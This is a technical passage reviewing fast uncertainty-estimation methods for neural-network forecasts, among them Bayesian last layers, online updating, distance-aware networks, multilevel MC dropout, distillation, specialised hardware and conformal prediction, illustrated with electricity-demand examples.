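The last layer of a regression network is usually a weighted sum. Let $\varphi$ be the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for an input, called its features. If the last layer's weights have a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the forecast and its variance are

$$\hat{y} = \mu^{\top}\varphi, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) = \varphi^{\top}\Sigma\,\varphi + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

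A Bayesian last layer estimates uncertainty in one pass, with no random draws. With 100 features, this adds about 10,000 multiplications. Last-layer Laplace calculates the covariance of the last layer's weights, $\Sigma$, after ordinary training. Variational Bayesian last layers, which Gillis and Trappenberg date to 2024, learn the distribution of those weights during training, so the features can adapt to it.

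Thompson and colleagues tested both methods as the final part of a fixed image network. The table gives the calibration error in per cent.

| Final part of the network | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.56 | 2.50 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 29.29 | 1.32 |
| Variational last layer | 5.43 | 1.88 |
| Exact method of Thompson and colleagues | 3.14 | 2.45 |
| MC dropout | 7.43 | 3.03 |
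| Ensemble of five | 8.42 | 3.17 |

Last-layer Laplace was the best method with ten classes and by far the worst with 100. The ensemble was at a disadvantage in this test because all its members shared the same features. On the eight regression datasets, the variational last layer had the worst average rank of the eight methods, and on two of the datasets its log-likelihood varied widely between random splits. These results give anyone using these methods good reason to check coverage on their own data.

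### Updating after every observation

A Gaussian last layer can also learn from each new outcome without any retraining. If $y$ arrives when the forecast was $\hat{y}$, the new mean and covariance are

$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{\Sigma\varphi\,(y - \hat{y})}{\varphi^{\top}\Sigma\varphi + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma\varphi\varphi^{\top}\Sigma}{\varphi^{\top}\Sigma\varphi + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

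If the features are fixed, this gives exactly the same result as refitting the layer on all the data. For example, if the layer's only uncertain weight is a constant offset with a standard deviation of 40 MW, and the noise has a standard deviation of 50 MW, the forecast variance is 1,600 + 2,500 = 4,100 MW². When demand is 82 MW above the forecast, the update raises the offset by 82 × 1,600/4,100 = 32 MW and reduces its standard deviation to 31 MW.

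The formula assumes that the true weights never change. After 100 observations, the offset moves by only about 1% of each new error, so the forecast would adapt very slowly if the pattern of demand shifted. A simple remedy is to add a little variance before every update. If 100 MW² is added each time, the offset keeps moving by about 18% of each error, however long the program has run. The amount to add depends on how fast conditions change, which the forecaster has to estimate.

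*Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) extends this kind of update to every layer. Its forward calculation is a version of moment propagation that tracks covariances. It can also add variance, called process noise, after each layer. A backward calculation then uses the covariances to correct the weights. The method can adapt the features as well as the last layer, but its matrices are much larger.

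### Networks that preserve distance

Every last-layer method depends on the features that the earlier layers produce. If those layers map a 40-degree afternoon to the same features as a 30-degree one, the last layer gives both the same variance. Distance-aware networks try to prevent this by keeping the features of unfamiliar inputs far from those of familiar ones.

Many modern networks consist of residual layers, which add a correction $h(x)$ to their input. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most $c$ times the distance between the inputs, with $c$ below 1, the layer's outputs are at least $1-c$ times as far apart as the inputs. Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by rescaling the weights during training.

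Different values of $c$ can give quite different uncertainty estimates on the same data. A low limit restricts what the network can learn, while a high one guarantees almost nothing about how much distance is preserved. After ten layers, at least 35% of the original distance remains if $c = 0.1$, but the guarantee falls to 0.1% if $c = 0.5$ and to a fraction of $10^{-10}$ if $c = 0.9$. These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve much more.

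The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process, so its variance grows with distance from the training features. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) instead fits a Gaussian to the features of each class after training and treats low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although it needs only one pass.

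The survey focuses on classification. A demand forecaster could use DDU's density to raise a warning, but would need another step to turn it into an interval because it is not a variance in megawatts.

### Stopping early and reusing passes

Some inputs need fewer passes than others. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) describes a program that checks after each draw whether it has enough evidence to settle the predicted class. It uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the program checks them. (An ordinary confidence interval would be wrong too often if the program stopped at the first favourable moment.)

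| Draws per image | Time per image | Agreement with the reference class |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.125 s | 98.4% |
| 136 | 0.566 s | 99.8% |
| Adaptive, 48.6 on average | 0.253 s | 99.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the adaptive method was 2.24 times faster than using the smallest fixed number of draws that gave the same agreement. Its checks took 0.055 seconds, about a fifth of its total time. A grid operator could use the same idea to decide whether demand is likely to exceed supply plus reserve. Estimating the ends of a 95% interval would normally take more draws than making a yes-or-no decision.

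Stopping early reduces the average time, which lowers the computing bill but may not help meet a deadline. Ambiguous inputs need the most passes, and they may arrive when a quick answer matters most. Stopping early also saves little time if the hardware runs all the passes as one batch.

For video, Postels and colleagues describe an earlier method that treats successive frames as pictures of the same scene. It makes only one dropout pass per frame and uses the spread of predictions over recent frames to estimate uncertainty. A forecaster could do the same with overlapping windows of recent data, but the spread would also reflect real changes in the inputs, so a sudden rise in demand could look like model uncertainty.

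### Multilevel dropout against a plain average

Pim and Pryer propose using multilevel Monte Carlo to get more accuracy from a given number of passes. The method is well established in physical simulation, where a program runs a coarse, fast version of the simulation many times, then corrects the result with a few runs that compare the coarse version with a finer, slower one.

In their dropout version, the levels are averages over 4, 8 and 16 passes. The program averages many groups of four passes, then adds the average difference between groups of eight and their first four passes, and then the difference between groups of 16 and their first eight. If the numbers of groups are $M_0$, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and one pass has variance $\mu_2$, their formula for the variance of the estimated mean is

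$$\mu_2\left[\frac{1}{4M_0} + \frac{1}{M_1}\left(\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{8}\right) + \frac{1}{M_2}\left(\frac{1}{8}-\frac{1}{16}\right)\right]$$

For a budget of 1,000 passes, Pim and Pryer give the best allocation as about 83, 42 and 21 groups. The formula then gives a variance of $0.009\,\mu_2$, nine times the $\mu_2/1{,}000$ from a plain average of 1,000 independent passes. If the outputs are Gaussian, their allocation is about 12 times worse than the ordinary sample variance for estimating the spread.

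These figures assume that the levels use separate passes, which is the only way their allocation adds up to 1,000 passes. The published algorithm reuses passes across levels, so the same allocation needs only about 667 passes. The variance of the mean is then $0.0045\,\mu_2$, still three times that of a plain average of 667 passes. In effect, the multilevel estimate gives a quarter of the passes no weight and an eighth of them a negative weight. No other allocation can have a lower variance than the plain average, because equal weights minimize the variance when the passes are independent and equally variable.

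Multilevel methods work in simulation because the coarse runs take less computing time. In MC dropout, every pass takes the same time, and an average of four passes is already unbiased, so the finer levels have no bias to correct. Pim and Pryer acknowledge that their levels differ only in sampling variance. They claim gains over ordinary MC dropout for the same amount of computation, but their tests at fixed computation compare multilevel allocations with one another, not with a plain average. A real gain would be possible if the lower level were a smaller network whose outputs closely followed those of the full one, a variation they mention but do not develop.

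### Distilling many passes into one

Distillation moves the repeated passes from prediction to training. The forecaster runs MC dropout, say, 100 times on each training input and records the mean and variance of the outputs. A second network then learns to produce both numbers in a single pass. Ahle and colleagues cite a 2021 method of this kind for real-time computer vision.

The second network learns the variance only for the inputs it trains on. If these include no 40-degree afternoons, its variance estimate for one is unreliable, yet the forecaster needs the estimate in such unfamiliar conditions. Adding artificial inputs to the training set can help if they resemble the conditions that later occur. The second network also reproduces any faults in the dropout spread. When the data change, the forecaster has to refit the first network, repeat the 100 passes and train the second network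 again.

### Spreading the passes over several processors

Özdemir and colleagues call their approach sampling parallelism. Each GPU holds a copy of the network and processes the same batch of data, but uses a different random seed and makes only its share of the draws. The GPUs then average their gradients and update the weights together. When the number of draws grew with the number of GPUs, the time per step stayed almost constant.

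Sampling parallelism mainly speeds up training and reduces the memory each GPU needs. For a fixed amount of work, the usual approach of dividing the data among GPUs was faster. With images, sampling parallelism also let each GPU alter the batch in its own random way, so training needed fewer passes through the data.

At prediction time, splitting 100 sequential passes of 2 milliseconds each across four GPUs could cut the total from 200 milliseconds to 50, plus the time the GPUs take to exchange results. They would need to exchange only the sum and the sum of squares of their outputs, but for a very small network the exchange could take longer than the passes. The total energy stays about the same, since the GPUs still run every pass.

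### Specialised chips

A chip designed for the task can save energy as well as time, as the accelerator in Ibrahim and colleagues' heart monitor did. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the user can configure, can also start a new pass before the previous one finishes. If a pass took 1 microsecond and the chip could start a new one every 0.02 microseconds, fifty passes would take about 2 microseconds instead of 50. This would meet the 10-microsecond trading deadline that sequential passes missed, if the chip can also generate the random masks quickly enough.

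In-memory chips multiply inside the memory that stores the weights, which avoids fetching them for every pass. Analog versions also have random errors, which a designer could use as the random draws, but the size of the errors would have to match the posterior.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) avoids random draws altogether on embedded and analog hardware. Its "Probabilistic Forward Pass" is a form of moment propagation that assumes independent units. To reduce conversions, each layer passes on either variances or average squares, depending on which the next layer uses.

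### Intervals from recent errors

Conformal prediction doesn't use a posterior. The forecaster keeps the absolute errors of $n$ past forecasts that the network did not train on, sorts them, and uses one of them as the half-width of the next interval. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, it is the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 past errors and a target coverage of 95%, the margin on each side of the forecast is the 95th smallest absolute error. If that error is 110 MW and the new forecast is 20,000 MW, the interval runs from 19,890 to 20,110 MW. Apart from the single pass through the network, the program only has to keep a sorted list of past errors.

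The guarantee holds if the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest. This argument works for any network and any error distribution, even with a small sample.

Plain conformal prediction gives every forecast an interval of the same width. Conformalised quantile regression, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to 2019, starts with the interval that quantile regression predicts, then widens or narrows it based on how far past outcomes fell outside or inside their predicted intervals. The interval can therefore be wider for the evening peak than for four in the morning. Besher and colleagues list several versions for energy forecasting.

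If errors grow from month to month, the newest error is more likely than the others to be the largest, so a 95% interval covers less than 95% of outcomes. The interval can also be too narrow when errors come in runs, because 99 consecutive errors may all come from a calm period. Using only recent errors helps with drift but leaves fewer of them, and with fewer than 19, a guaranteed 95% interval would have to be infinitely wide.

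Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for such series. After each outcome, the program changes the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses for the next interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. The changes cancel out at one miss for every 19 hits.

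This version needs no assumption about the data. Whenever $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ can never drift far. The average miss rate over $N$ forecasts therefore differs from 5% by at most about $1/(\gamma N)$. After 10,000 forecasts, or about a week at one a minute, the difference is less than one percentage point.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A program that alternated between intervals that were far too wide and far too narrow could satisfy it, so the forecaster still has to check the Winkler score. With the settings above, six misses in a row make the next interval infinitely wide. A smaller $\gamma$ avoids this but makes the method react more slowly. The method also can't adjust for a miss until the outcome is known, which for a 30-minute forecast is half an hour after the forecast is made.

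Conformal prediction does not estimate epistemic uncertainty either. On the first 40-degree afternoon, a plain conformal interval is as wide as on any other day, because the past errors used to set its width include none from such an afternoon. A posterior could widen the interval in advance. It could not have done so for a change like the one in MacKay's building, where the inputs looked normal, but an adaptive conformal interval with live meter readings would have begun to widen after the first misses.

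A forecaster can combine the two by dividing each past error by the standard deviation $s$ that the network gave at the time. If the 95th smallest ratio is 2.6, the next interval is the forecast plus or minus $2.6s$. Intervals are then wider where the network gives a larger $s$, with their overall scale set by recent errors. With a last-layer formula for $s$, the procedure needs one pass through the network, one small matrix calculation and a sorted list of ratios.
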